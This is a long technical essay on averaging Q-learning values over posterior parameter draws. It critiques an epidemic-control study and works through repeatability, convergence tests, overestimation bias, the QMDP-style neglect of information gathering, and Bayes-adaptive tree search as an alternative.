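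Isolating the effect of averaging would require comparing the same Q-learning controller with 25 draws, with one draw and with the posterior mean, which the paper does not do. The one-draw and posterior-mean runs would each have taken only about a twenty-fifth of the training time. A fair test would also give a single table 20 million updates, to separate the effect of more draws from that of more training.

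Such gaps are common in this field. In *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) reviewed studies that use reinforcement learning to choose epidemic measures. They found simplified economic costs, uneven calibration and little analysis of uncertainty or policy robustness.

### Test epidemics from the planner's own model

The test epidemics come from the same 14-group simulator that the controllers use for planning. Iannucci and colleagues drew the transmission rates for these epidemics from the posterior based on the full record, up to June 2021. The controllers didn't have these rates, but they had the correct model structure and the correct value of every fixed parameter, so their model could not be misspecified in the tests. For example, the implausible rate of admission to intensive care does no harm when the test epidemic has the same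 rate.

The controllers also used some information from after the decision dates. The average incubation and infectious periods come from bed counts up to December 2020, four months after the first decision. The algorithm also takes the vaccination record for all 300 days as an input, so a plan made in November 2020, which simulates 100 days ahead, could include doses that people received in January and February. Both controllers had these advantages, so the comparison between them is not much affected, but the comparison with the government is less fair because ministers had to decide without this information.

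### What a table of bed counts leaves out

The table has one row for each range of bed counts and no other information about the epidemic. A count of 1,000 may occur while infections are rising fast or weeks after they peaked, and Q-learning combines both situations in one entry.

The controller's choice at 1,000 beds can depend on how often infections happened to be rising or falling there during training. Suppose that with rising infections, a full lockdown is worth −50,000 and no restrictions −90,000, while with falling infections, a lockdown is worth −40,000 and no restrictions −20,000. If infections are rising in half of the training visits to this row, the entries for lockdown and no restrictions approach −45,000 and −55,000, and the controller chooses a lockdown. If they are rising in only a quarter of the visits, the entries approach −42,500 and −37,500, and the controller chooses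 no restrictions.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a tutorial on decision problems with hidden information, states the general result. Q-learning on an incomplete state still converges if the simulator chooses actions by a fixed exploration rule and every combination of state and action keeps coming up. However, the Q-values it converges to can depend on the exploration rule, whereas with a complete state all such rules lead to the same Q-values. The Q-values can also depend on the rule when a builder divides a complete state into bins.

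Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence under the broader condition that, for each state-action pair, the long-run averages of the rewards and next states that follow converge. Returning the simulator to the same hidden state for every episode helps meet this condition. But the epidemic controller's exploration rule changes during training, because the share of random choices falls and the best entry in a row of the value table can change. The result for fixed exploration rules therefore doesn't apply, and the broader one applies only if the averages converge anyway.

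Convergence doesn't make the resulting policy good, either. Q-learning treats the incomplete state as if it were complete, and *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) points out that dynamic programming, which Q-learning is based on, can't find the best policy for such a state. Another method can, but according to *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) it is practical only for very small problems. The tutorial gives an upper limit on the loss. The limit is small if the table's state predicts the next reward and the next state well, but it multiplies the prediction errors by 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 for a discount factor of 0.95, so even moderate errors make the limit useless in practice.

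The current decision is probably less affected than the example above suggests. Every episode starts from the drawn hidden state, and if it also starts in the bin of the observed bed count, as the paper specifies for the threshold rule, the row used for the current decision receives 80,000 updates from the right situation. Errors can still enter through the best entry of the next row. If rewards stay roughly constant over time, the 100 simulated days account for only 40 per cent of the value at the start of an episode. The other 60 per cent comes from the entry for the bin where the episode ends, and that entry combines different stages of the epidemic.

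The table also omits how long the current restrictions have lasted, although the controller's own record contains this information. At a cost weight of 0.2, a full lockdown costs 8,800 in its first ten days and 40,800 in days 21 to 30, but the table has one entry for both periods. Iannucci and colleagues mention that the state could include the day count, but they leave it out for simplicity.

A better state need not make the table much larger. A table with 40 bed-count bins, two trends (rising or falling), four categories for the length of the current restrictions and four actions has 1,280 entries, while the current table has 800. Coarser bins would lose little, because at 1,000 occupied beds the measurement noise in the model spreads the reported count over about 15 of the current bins. Theory also supports adding recent counts. Kara and Yüksel show that a short window of past observations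 and actions leads to nearly optimal policies if the influence of older observations on the estimate of the hidden state fades fast enough.

### A convergence test that can pass too early

Iannucci and colleagues consider the averaged table converged when two conditions hold. First, the largest change in any entry between consecutive episodes must fall below a small fraction, for example between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, of the highest value this change reached in the first 2,000 episodes. Second, the best actions must differ from those after the previous episode in less than 1 per cent of cases. In their plot for three of the decisions at a cost weight of 0.2, the largest change drops quickly and then stays low.

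Both conditions compare neighbouring episodes, so slow drift can satisfy them. For example, if the best action changes in one of the 200 rows every 100 episodes, no comparison shows a difference of more than 0.5 per cent, but there would be 800 such changes over 80,000 episodes.

The shrinking learning rate can also make the test pass while the error is still large. Suppose a system has one state, one action, a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, so the correct Q-value is 20. The entry starts at zero, and the learning rate is 1/n at the n-th update. After about 56,000 updates, each change is less than a hundred-thousandth of the first one, which would satisfy the stricter version of the test, but the entry is only 8.8. After 800,000 updates it is only 10.2.

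This is a known weakness of the 1/n rule. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) cites a proof that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) calls the algorithm "terribly slow" in this case. Both recommend a learning rate of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which is 20/(20 + n) for a discount factor of 0.95.

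The epidemic controller uses a learning rate of 45/(45 + k), which shrinks more slowly than the recommended rate. The paper doesn't specify what k counts. If k counts the updates to each entry separately, the rule works well, and the entry in the one-state example is within 0.02 of the correct value after 1,000 updates. If k counts all updates to the table, an entry that comes up once in every 800 updates would reach only 0.4 after 1,000 visits. The learning rate would also be about 17,000 times smaller at the end of training than at the start, which alone could bring the changes below the looser limit of a ten-thousandth.

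Errors in a row can affect the decision only if they differ across the four actions. They probably do, because Q-learning updates the action that currently looks best far more often than the others. A builder can check whether training was long enough by training the same draw from two very different starting tables. If the tables still differ noticeably in the relevant row at the end, training was too short, however small the last changes were.

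A second run with new draws could choose a different action even if the first run converged perfectly. The convergence test uses the same 25 draws throughout training, so it can't measure how much the choice depends on the draws.

The ten simulated epidemics don't measure agreement either. Their bed counts differ after the first ten days, so different restrictions may be appropriate in two runs of the same controller. Only the first decision is based on the same record in all ten, and the ten actions chosen there would have given a small but direct measure of the agreement rate.

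## How many draws make the chosen action repeatable

How often a rerun with new draws chooses a different action depends on the action gap, the spread between draws and K.

### The standard error of the averaged difference

Under posterior draw k, the Q-values of two actions a and b in the same state s differ by d_k = Q_k(s,a) − Q_k(s,b). Across the posterior, d_k has mean δ, the gap the controller would find with unlimited draws, and standard deviation σ. The sum of K independent draws of d_k has variance Kσ², and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². The average difference therefore has variance σ²/K and a standard error, or typical distance from δ, of σ/√K.

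The average of many draws is roughly normally distributed. If δ is positive, a run picks the worse action b whenever its averaged difference falls below zero, which has probability

p = Φ(−δ√K/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Two independent runs disagree if exactly one of them picks b, which has probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). A gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 give these results:

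| K | Standard error | Chance p of the worse action | Chance that two runs disagree | Expected loss, 2 × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 42% | 49% | 0.84 |
| 25 | 2 | 16% | 27% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 4% | 0.05 |

With one draw, two runs choose the same action only slightly more than half the time. Bringing disagreement below 1 per cent takes about 166 draws when the gap δ is 2 and about 660 when it is 1, because the required number of draws, K, is proportional to (σ/δ)². At 25 draws, the only number Iannucci and colleagues report using, disagreement stays below 5 per cent only where the gap exceeds 0.39σ.

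The production line is about as hard a case as the one in the table. Its gap is 0.14 and the standard deviation between draws is 0.67, so two runs with 25 draws each disagree about 24 per cent of the time, and getting the disagreement below 1 per cent takes about 143 draws. For a single draw, the normal approximation gives p = 41 per cent, slightly above the 37 per cent posterior probability that running slow is better.

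### Choosing K from a trial run

The builder doesn't know δ and σ in advance but can estimate both from the K differences in a trial run. Suppose 25 draws give an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 2, so the true gap could easily be 0 or 4.

The estimated gap is also too large on average when the actions are close, because it is the highest estimate minus the second highest and so can't be negative. If two actions are equal and the standard error of the difference between their estimates is 2, the estimated gap still averages 1.6, so an estimated gap of 2 is weak evidence that one action is better.

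The builder should compare the gap with its standard error and add draws if the ratio is below about three. The sample sizes are best fixed beforehand, for example at 25, 100 and 400 draws, because checking after every new draw and stopping as soon as the ratio is high enough makes a large ratio more likely to occur by chance.

### Using the same draws for every action

In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two actions' values, which can be much smaller than the standard deviation of either value. Suppose each value has a standard deviation of 50 across draws, because a severe epidemic leads to bad outcomes whatever the controller does, and the two values have a correlation of 0.98. The variance of the difference is 50² + 50² − 2 × 0.98 × 50², or 100, so σ is 10. Evaluating a and b on separate sets of draws would remove the correlation and raise σ to 71, so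 the same precision would take 50 times as many draws.

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Posterior-averaged Q-learning applies it to the parameters automatically, because each table contains all actions for one draw. The threshold rule in the epidemic study may not apply it, since the text describes one set of 25 draws per decision but the pseudocode takes new draws for every candidate triple of thresholds. If the code follows the pseudocode, the differences the search finds between triples are partly due to their different draws, which would be another reason the threshold rule's rewards varied more than Q-learning's.

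The technique also works for random events inside the simulator. A builder can compare the two leading actions by simulating both with the same parameter set, hidden state and sequence of random numbers. This helps if both actions respond to the random numbers in similar ways. If a sequence that is good for one action is bad for the other, the correlation is negative and separate random numbers would be better.

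Two runs with the same seed use the same 25 draws and random numbers, so they always choose the same action. Their agreement doesn't show that the choice would repeat with new draws.

### Noise from unfinished learning

The variation considered so far comes only from the draws, but each table also contains noise from its own training, because Q-learning stops after a finite number of random updates. If the draws contribute a standard deviation of 8 to the difference and learning contributes 6, the total standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10.

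Training twice on some of the draws, with different seeds, makes it possible to measure the two parts of the variance. Half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates the variance from learning, and the rest comes from the draws.

Extra computing time usually reduces error more when used for more draws than for longer training on each draw. Suppose the learning noise falls with the square root of training time. Training each of 25 tables four times as long then cuts the learning part from 6 to 3 and the standard error from 2 to 1.7. Training four times as many tables takes the same computing time and cuts the standard error to 1. The exception is when training is so short that every table errs in the same direction. For example, if all tables start from the same initial values, as in the epidemic controller, and training stops too early, they all stay too close to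 those values, and averaging doesn't remove the error.

Learning noise is much larger with neural networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the Q-table with a neural network, on Atari games. A single training update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, an update still changed it in about 5 per cent. Most switches were between actions with different effects. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

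Two runs with identical draws and seeds could therefore choose different actions in many states just because one stopped an update later. Churn was lower where action gaps were larger, and a training method that artificially lowers the values of actions that appear worse reduced churn substantially. But widening the gaps this way adds no information about which action is best.

### Error that all tables share

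Averaging removes an error only to the extent that it differs between tables. If the errors of any two tables have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

The formula comes from adding K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by K². With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 25 draws give a variance of 13.6 instead of 4, about what seven independent draws would give. The variance stays above 10 however many draws are used, so the standard error stays above 3.16, which is more than the gap of 2.

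Reruns reveal an error shared by all the draws only if it changes from run to run. It does when each run picks one random starting table for all its draws. With the numbers above, two such runs would still disagree 39 per cent of the time however large K is. An error from a wrongly fixed parameter, a missing mechanism or a misleading record is the same in every run, so reruns don't reveal it.

If an error shared by all the simulators reverses the sign of the gap, more draws make the controller choose the wrong action more consistently. Suppose action a is truly better by 2, but a wrong fixed parameter lowers its value by 3 in every simulator, so the expected estimate of the gap is −1. With σ = 10 and one draw, 46 per cent of runs choose a, and two runs agree about half the time. With 100 draws, 16 per cent choose a, and two runs agree 73 per cent of the time. With 900 draws, about one run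 in 700 chooses a, and two runs agree 99.7 per cent of the time.

Research on ranking and selection, the problem of finding the best of several simulated options, has met the same difficulty. Its standard procedures run enough simulations to guarantee a chosen probability of picking the best option. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), these procedures may miss this target when the simulator's inputs are uncertain. Running more simulations only makes the answer more precise for the assumed inputs. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (2022) points out that all the options share one input model, so the best option depends on that model's parameters.

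### Why near-ties stay unstable

A controller has many states, and in some of them two actions will be almost equally good. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and σ is 10 everywhere, the average chance of disagreement is about 0.56/√K, or 11 per cent with 25 draws and 6 per cent with 100. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 3,200 draws. Disagreement falls much faster in a single state with a clear gap, but across all states, most of the remaining disagreement comes from near-ties.

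Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can be perfectly replicable, even on simple problems. For example, at some wear rate, running fast and running slow have exactly equal value, and near that rate small differences in the data determine which action is chosen.

Choosing the wrong action in a near-tie loses little reward if the averaged values are right. With 25 draws and σ = 10, the expected loss from picking the wrong one of two actions is at most 0.34, whatever the gap between their values. Near-ties can still matter if the actions differ in ways the reward omits, or if operators have to explain why the recommendation changed overnight.

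The controller could also recognise a near-tie and decline to choose. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) did this for classifiers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They trained several networks from different random starts, let them vote and ran a statistical test on the two leading categories. If the lead could be due to chance, the ensemble gave no answer. With ten networks and a 5 per cent significance level, it answers only if the vote is at least nine to one. Across seven datasets, ensembles of ten never gave conflicting answers, and on most datasets they abstained on 1 to 5 per cent of inputs. Black and colleagues note that an answer nearly all networks share can still be wrong. A controller has to do something at every step, so it needs a default, such as keeping the current action.

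Zhang and colleagues instead use a fixed order of preference. Their planner draws a random tolerance, collects all actions whose values are within that tolerance of the best, and takes the first in the order. Small errors change the choice only if they move an action across the tolerance, so reruns produce one of a limited number of policies. Two runs that share the same random threshold are even more likely to agree. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a threshold to decide whether a state-action pair has enough data, and two runs can decide differently only if the threshold falls between their estimates.

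Eaton and colleagues apply the same principle by rounding estimates to a grid with a random offset that both runs share. If the two runs' estimates differ by 2 and the grid has a width of 20, the rounded values differ only 10 per cent of the time. But rounding can move a value by up to 10, so an action that is almost 20 worse than the best one may look equal to it. A wider grid makes agreement more likely but allows larger losses.

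Replicability guarantees also require more data, though the known requirement has fallen. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) gives an algorithm for small problems that needs a number of samples growing roughly as S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The previous best bound for a learner that has to explore for itself was S⁷A⁷. With 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants, the requirement drops from about 10¹⁸ samples to 40,000.

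### A rare catastrophe

All the calculations above assume that the average is roughly normal, which fails when a few draws contribute far more to it than the rest. Suppose action A costs 100 in 99 per cent of the posterior and 1,000,000 in the remaining 1 per cent, while action B always costs 500. The expected cost of A is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099, so B is much better.

With 25 draws, the chance of getting no catastrophic draw is 0.99²⁵, or 78 per cent. In those runs A appears to cost 100, and the controller chooses it. A single catastrophic draw raises the average cost of A to about 40,000, and the controller chooses B. Two runs therefore agree 65 per cent of the time, on A in 60 per cent of cases and on B in 5 per cent. With 500 draws, the chance of getting no catastrophic draw falls to 0.7 per cent, and even one such draw raises the average cost of A above 500.

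Under the normal formula, only 31 per cent of runs would choose A at K = 25. Comparing the gap with its standard error doesn't help either. When a run has no catastrophic draw, A costs 100 and B costs 500 in all 25 draws, so the estimated standard error is zero. The choice therefore looks completely certain in exactly those runs that choose the wrong action.

To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one draw from a region with probability q, the builder needs about 3/q draws, which is 300 in this example. Training 300 tables may take too much compute, but drawing parameters takes little. The builder can simulate a few fixed policies under thousands of draws, find the parameter sets that lead to disaster and include some of them among the 25 training draws. The average must then weight the ordinary and catastrophic groups by their posterior probabilities. With 20 ordinary draws and 5 catastrophic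 ones, this gives the correct cost of A, 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000.

The number of draws needed depends on whether the disaster is caused by the parameters or by chance. If every simulator had a 1 per cent chance of disaster each time the controller took action A, each table's training would include many disasters, and 25 draws would be plenty. But 25 draws can be too few when the disaster is nearly certain under a few parameter sets and impossible under the others.

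More draws also don't correct a posterior with the wrong tail. Records of ordinary operation contain little information about extreme parameter values, so whether the catastrophic region has a probability of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent may depend mostly on the prior. At 0.01 per cent, the expected cost of A is about 200, and A is the better choice. The builder should repeat the calculation with another plausible prior before relying on either answer.

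### Why noisy values come out too high

Q-learning also has an error that averaging the finished tables doesn't remove. Each update uses the highest entry for the next state, and the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each entry is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The larger entry is +10 three times out of four and −10 otherwise, so it averages 5 instead of 0.

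Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, cite a result that if the errors in the Q-values are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε and there are n actions, the average overestimate in an update is at most γε(n − 1)/(n + 1). With four actions, ε = 10 and γ = 0.95, this is 5.7. The inflated value is then used to update earlier states. If the same overestimate arose at every step, it would accumulate to 5.7/(1 − 0.95) = 114.

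The bias can change which action is chosen because it is larger in states where the actions have similar values. An action that leads to such a state is overvalued relative to one that leads to a state with a clearly best action.

In posterior-averaged Q-learning, each table is updated using the maximum over its own noisy entries, so all K tables are biased upward. Averaging 25 of them cuts the noise by a factor of five but does not reduce the bias. Longer training reduces the bias because it reduces the noise that causes it. Double Q-learning uses one table to pick the next action and another to estimate its value, which replaces the overestimate with a usually moderate underestimate.

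### Averaging inside the learning target

Researchers working with neural networks have tried to reduce the bias by averaging value estimates before taking the maximum. A DQN moves its value estimates towards a target, the reward plus the discounted highest value in the next state, which it computes with an older copy of itself. Averaged-DQN instead averages the estimates of the last K copies.

Anschel and colleagues analysed a simple chain of states and showed that errors accumulate along it. With γ = 0.99 and a long chain, the variance at the first state is up to 50 times that of a single error. Averaging K independently trained networks divides this variance by K. In their model, averaging the last K copies of one network reduces the variance even more, assuming the errors of successive copies are uncorrelated.

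They tested the method on three Atari games with seven training runs each. These are the average scores, with standard deviations between runs in brackets:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | not reported |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

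Average scores rose with K, apart from the tie on Breakout. Anschel and colleagues also report that variability between runs fell as K grew, but their numbers only partly support this. On Seaquest, the standard deviation was more than four times as large with 15 copies as with 5, and it was also larger relative to the score.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks*, introduced MeanQ, which averages the Q-values of five networks, both to compute the target and to choose actions. The networks learn from the same stored experience, but each samples its own batches, which keeps their errors from becoming too similar. After 100,000 steps of play, MeanQ beat SUNRISE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, on 16 of 26 Atari games, and its average score relative to human players was 68 per cent higher than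 SUNRISE's.

Two control experiments tested whether the gain came from extra computation. A single network five times as large did not improve significantly on the standard one, and five times as many updates made performance worse. Liang and colleagues also found that networks trained on identical batches performed worse than networks trained on their own batches, as the formula with ρ predicts. Averaging older copies of one network performed worse still, although the analysis by Anschel and colleagues favours it over averaging separate networks.

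Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested whether the gain persists in larger networks. They combined five copies of BBF, a strong Atari agent with about 39 million parameters, into MeanQ-BBF and compared it with the original BBF and with a single BBF network widened to a similar total size. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is average human play, and the aggregate is the mean of the middle half of all runs.

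| Agent | Parameters | Aggregate score | Computing time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Widened BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games and the widened network on 19. Part of the improvement may come from switching off double Q-learning and the older copy of the network, which Feigenbaum and colleagues also did. They tried only K = 5 networks, so the experiment doesn't show how the benefit depends on K.

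MeanQ-BBF scored higher than BBF on average, but its results were not more repeatable. Each agent had five training runs per game, and the standard deviation between runs was larger for MeanQ-BBF in 16 of the 26 games. On Breakout, for example, the average score fell from 342 to 187 while the standard deviation rose from 48 to 108. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the data don't support the claim that averaging networks makes training results more predictable.

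These experiments also differ from posterior averaging because all the networks learn the same game. If a builder applied the method across posterior draws, every Q_k would learn from the same averaged next-state values. Q̄ would then be the solution for a single simulator whose transition probabilities are the average of those in the K simulators, which is equivalent to redrawing the parameters at every step. In the hospital example, that simulator predicts 2.59-fold growth instead of 3.60-fold. A builder can avoid this by averaging in the target only among networks trained on the same draw. For Q-tables, even this should help little, because Liang and colleagues state that learning with tables can't benefit from a simple mean.

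## What the averaged value assumes about the future

As the number of draws grows, the controller's choice settles on the action with the highest posterior average of the optimal Q-values. That action can still be wrong, even if the posterior is correct and every Q-table has converged, because the Q-function for each draw assumes that the controller will know the true parameters from the next step on.

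### Where the assumption enters

Under draw k, the optimal Q-value of action a in state s is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P_k(s′|s,a) max Q_k(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, P_k is the probability of reaching s′ under draw k, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Averaging over the draws gives

Q̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ (1/K) Σ_k Σ P_k(s′|s,a) max Q_k(s′,a′)

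The maximum is inside the sum over k, so each draw can use a different next action in the same state s′, but a real controller in s′ has to pick one action without knowing which draw is true.

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed this rule, called QMDP, in 1995 for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), decision problems where the controller can't see the whole state. An unknown parameter can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes. QMDP solves the problem as if the state were visible, then averages the resulting Q-values, weighting each state by its probability. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step.

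The averaged value is never lower than the Bayes-optimal value. Suppose a controller takes action a in state s and then follows any policy that can learn about θ only from its observations. If draw k is the true model, the controller's expected return is at most Q_k(s,a), the return of the best possible continuation in that model. Averaged over the draws, its return is therefore at most Q̄(s,a). This limit also applies to the Bayes-optimal policy, which is one of these policies. The two values are equal only if the same continuation is best under every draw.

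An overestimate that is the same for every action does not affect which action the controller chooses, but one that is larger for actions that leave the controller uncertain can change the choice.

### Commit, inspect or play safe

A delivery robot has a load for one of two docks, each equally likely to be correct. It has three options. It can commit by driving into a corridor where it must choose left or right blindly, with a reward of +10 at the correct dock and −10 at the wrong one. It can inspect a sign that shows the correct dock, for a reward of −1, and then deliver the load for +10. Or it can play safe and return the load for +4. Rewards are not discounted.

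| Action | Q-value if left is correct | Q-value if right is correct | Averaged Q-value | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Inspect | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Play safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot commits in both tables, going left in the one trained on the "left" draw and right in the one trained on the "right" draw. Committing earns 10 in each table, so the average is 10, but a robot that doesn't know which dock is correct earns 0 on average in the corridor.

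Committing has the highest Q-value in every draw, and by the same margin, so the standard error of the gap is zero. Every run therefore commits, regardless of seed or number of draws, and scores 9 points less on average than it would by inspecting. Runs differ only once the robot is in the corridor, where a robot with 25 draws goes to the dock that has the higher Q-value in at least 13 of them. Two runs pick the same dock half the time.

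Under the averaged rule, the agent never gives up reward solely to gain information. Reading the sign has a reward of -1 and doesn't improve the result in either table, because each table is computed as if the correct dock for its draw were already known. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä (2025) write in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* that QMDP makes information gathering "incidental, rather than intentional".

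The rule also assumes that the controller will receive information that may never come. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, give an example in which a controller has to guess which of two equally likely states it is in. A correct guess gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives 0, and waiting gives no reward and reveals nothing. The best policy is to guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at the discount factor γ, which is at least 0.9 in the example, because it assumes that the state will be visible after the wait. The controller therefore waits, learns nothing, and keeps waiting, so it never receives a reward. Krale and colleagues note that a tighter bound, which assumes the state is revealed one step later, also gives waiting a higher value than guessing.

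### The value of perfect information

A builder can use the per-draw tables to look for this problem. The value of perfect information is the gain from learning the true parameters now instead of after the next action:

VPI(s) = (1/K) Σ_k max Q_k(s,a) − max Q̄(s,a)

The first term uses the best action for each draw, while the second uses a single action for all draws. The first term is never lower, so the value of perfect information is never negative. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) presents the first term as perhaps the simplest approximation for a POMDP.

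In the robot's first state, the value of perfect information is 10 − 10 = 0, because committing is the best action under every draw. In the corridor, it is 10 − 0 = 10. A builder who checks only the current decision would conclude that the uncertainty doesn't matter, so the check has to cover the states that the controller will reach later.

The values along the path also add up to something useful. At the next state, Q̄ credits the controller with the average of the draws' best values, but the controller can only take the action with the best average. The difference between the two is the value of perfect information in that state, and the same difference arises at every later step. For a controller that updates its posterior after each step and takes the action with the highest average, the averaged value therefore exceeds the expected return by exactly

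γ VPI(s₁) + γ² VPI(s₂) + γ³ VPI(s₃) + …

averaged over the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that the controller reaches, with its posterior at the time. For the robot, the sum is 10, the difference between the averaged value of 10 and the true value of 0. Since the Bayes-optimal value is at most the averaged value, the sum is also an upper limit on what the controller loses by averaging.

On the production line, this limit is about 2 per cent of the return. With 4 wear events in 20 fast runs, the value of perfect information is 0.2 for a sound machine and zero for a worn one, because repair is the only action for a worn machine. New data don't raise these values on average, so with a discount factor of 0.8, their discounted sum is at most 0.2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8. A factory with this record can average the Q-values without much concern.

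To run the check, the builder simulates the averaged controller, taking each draw in turn as the true parameters. During each simulation, the builder reweights the draws as observations come in and computes the value of perfect information in every state visited. This needs no further training. But the result is only as accurate as the tables, and in the epidemic controller many rows receive few updates.

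A simpler check compares the averaged value of the chosen action with the controller's average return in these simulations. For the robot, the averaged value is 10 and the simulated return is about 0. Q-learning's upward bias also inflates the averaged value, so a modest difference could come from either that bias or the averaging.

### Three calculations with the same draws

The same posterior draws can produce three different controllers, depending on when the calculation combines them.

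The first averages the finished tables. The second trains a single table in a simulator that picks a new draw before every step, which amounts to solving the posterior-mean model, in which each transition has its average probability. For the robot, this gives the correct value of 0 for committing. But the sign then describes the previous step's draw, which doesn't help predict the correct dock under the next one. Inspecting therefore appears to be worth −1, and the robot takes the safe option. The posterior-mean model can also make an action look too good. In the hospital example, it underestimates the growth and so overvalues doing nothing.

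Bayes-adaptive planning makes the controller's knowledge part of the state. For the robot, each state combines its position with its current probabilities for the two docks, and every simulated observation updates those probabilities. Researchers call this enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its best policy, called the Bayes-optimal policy, gathers information when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the reward given up to get it.

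| Calculation | Commit | Inspect | Play safe | Choice | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of finished tables | 10 | 9 | 4 | Commit | 0 |
| One table, new draw at every step | 0 | −1 | 4 | Play safe | 4 |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | 0 | 9 | 4 | Inspect | 9 |

The number of possible states of knowledge is usually far too large for an exact solution. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced an approximate method, BAMCP, that builds a search tree from the current state:

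1. Draw one model from the posterior.
2. Simulate a run in this model, keeping it fixed throughout. In the part of the tree already explored, choose actions that have earned high returns so far or that few runs have tried.
3. Record the return of each action under the history of actions and observations that led to it.
4. Repeat with new draws until time runs out, then take the action with the highest average return.

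BAMCP keeps each draw fixed for a whole run, as posterior-averaged Q-learning does, but all its draws share one tree. In the corridor, the robot's history is the same under both draws, so the tree holds a single value for going left, which averages to 0. Only runs from the "left" draw reach the branch where the sign has shown "left", so going left is worth 10 there. Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows.

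For the epidemic, a plan over 100 days has ten decisions with four restriction levels each. That makes about a million sequences, even before counting the different bed counts that could follow each decision. Tree search doesn't have to try them all, because it concentrates on the promising ones and needs to choose only the next restriction level. It could use the simulator and the paired draws that Iannucci and colleagues already have.

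A simulator may also switch models between steps if it updates the models' probabilities after each step. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an ensemble of learned models. After each simulated step, their method raises the weight of the networks that gave the step a high probability, then draws the next step from the reweighted ensemble. In the hospital example, a first day with growth of 1.2 would rule out the factor of 1.0 for the rest of that run, and the expected growth, averaged over all runs, would be the correct 3.60-fold.

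### Averaging the values of one policy

The upward error comes from the maximum in the formula. If the controller follows the same policy π under every draw, the formula has no maximum, and the average of the values Q_k^π(s,a) is exactly the expected return, under those draws, of taking action a and then following π. The policy may depend on observations, but not directly on which draw is true.

Suppose the robot's policy is to follow the sign if it has read it and to go left otherwise. Committing is then worth +10 under the "left" draw and −10 under the "right" draw, which averages to 0. Inspecting is worth 9 and playing safe is worth 4, so the robot correctly chooses to inspect first.

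The epidemic study evaluates each triple of thresholds by averaging its return over the posterior draws, so the estimate doesn't assume any future knowledge of the parameters. The study's Q-learning controller can choose from a much wider range of policies, but its values do assume that knowledge. The method used for the thresholds works for any set of policies, so a builder can also search for the one policy with the highest average return over all the draws.

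### When averaging is sound

Averaging optimal Q-values is exact in a one-step problem. If the controller makes only one decision, there is no next action to maximise over, and Q̄ is the expected result of each action. This holds even if the consequences last for years, as long as no later decision depends on the unknown parameters.

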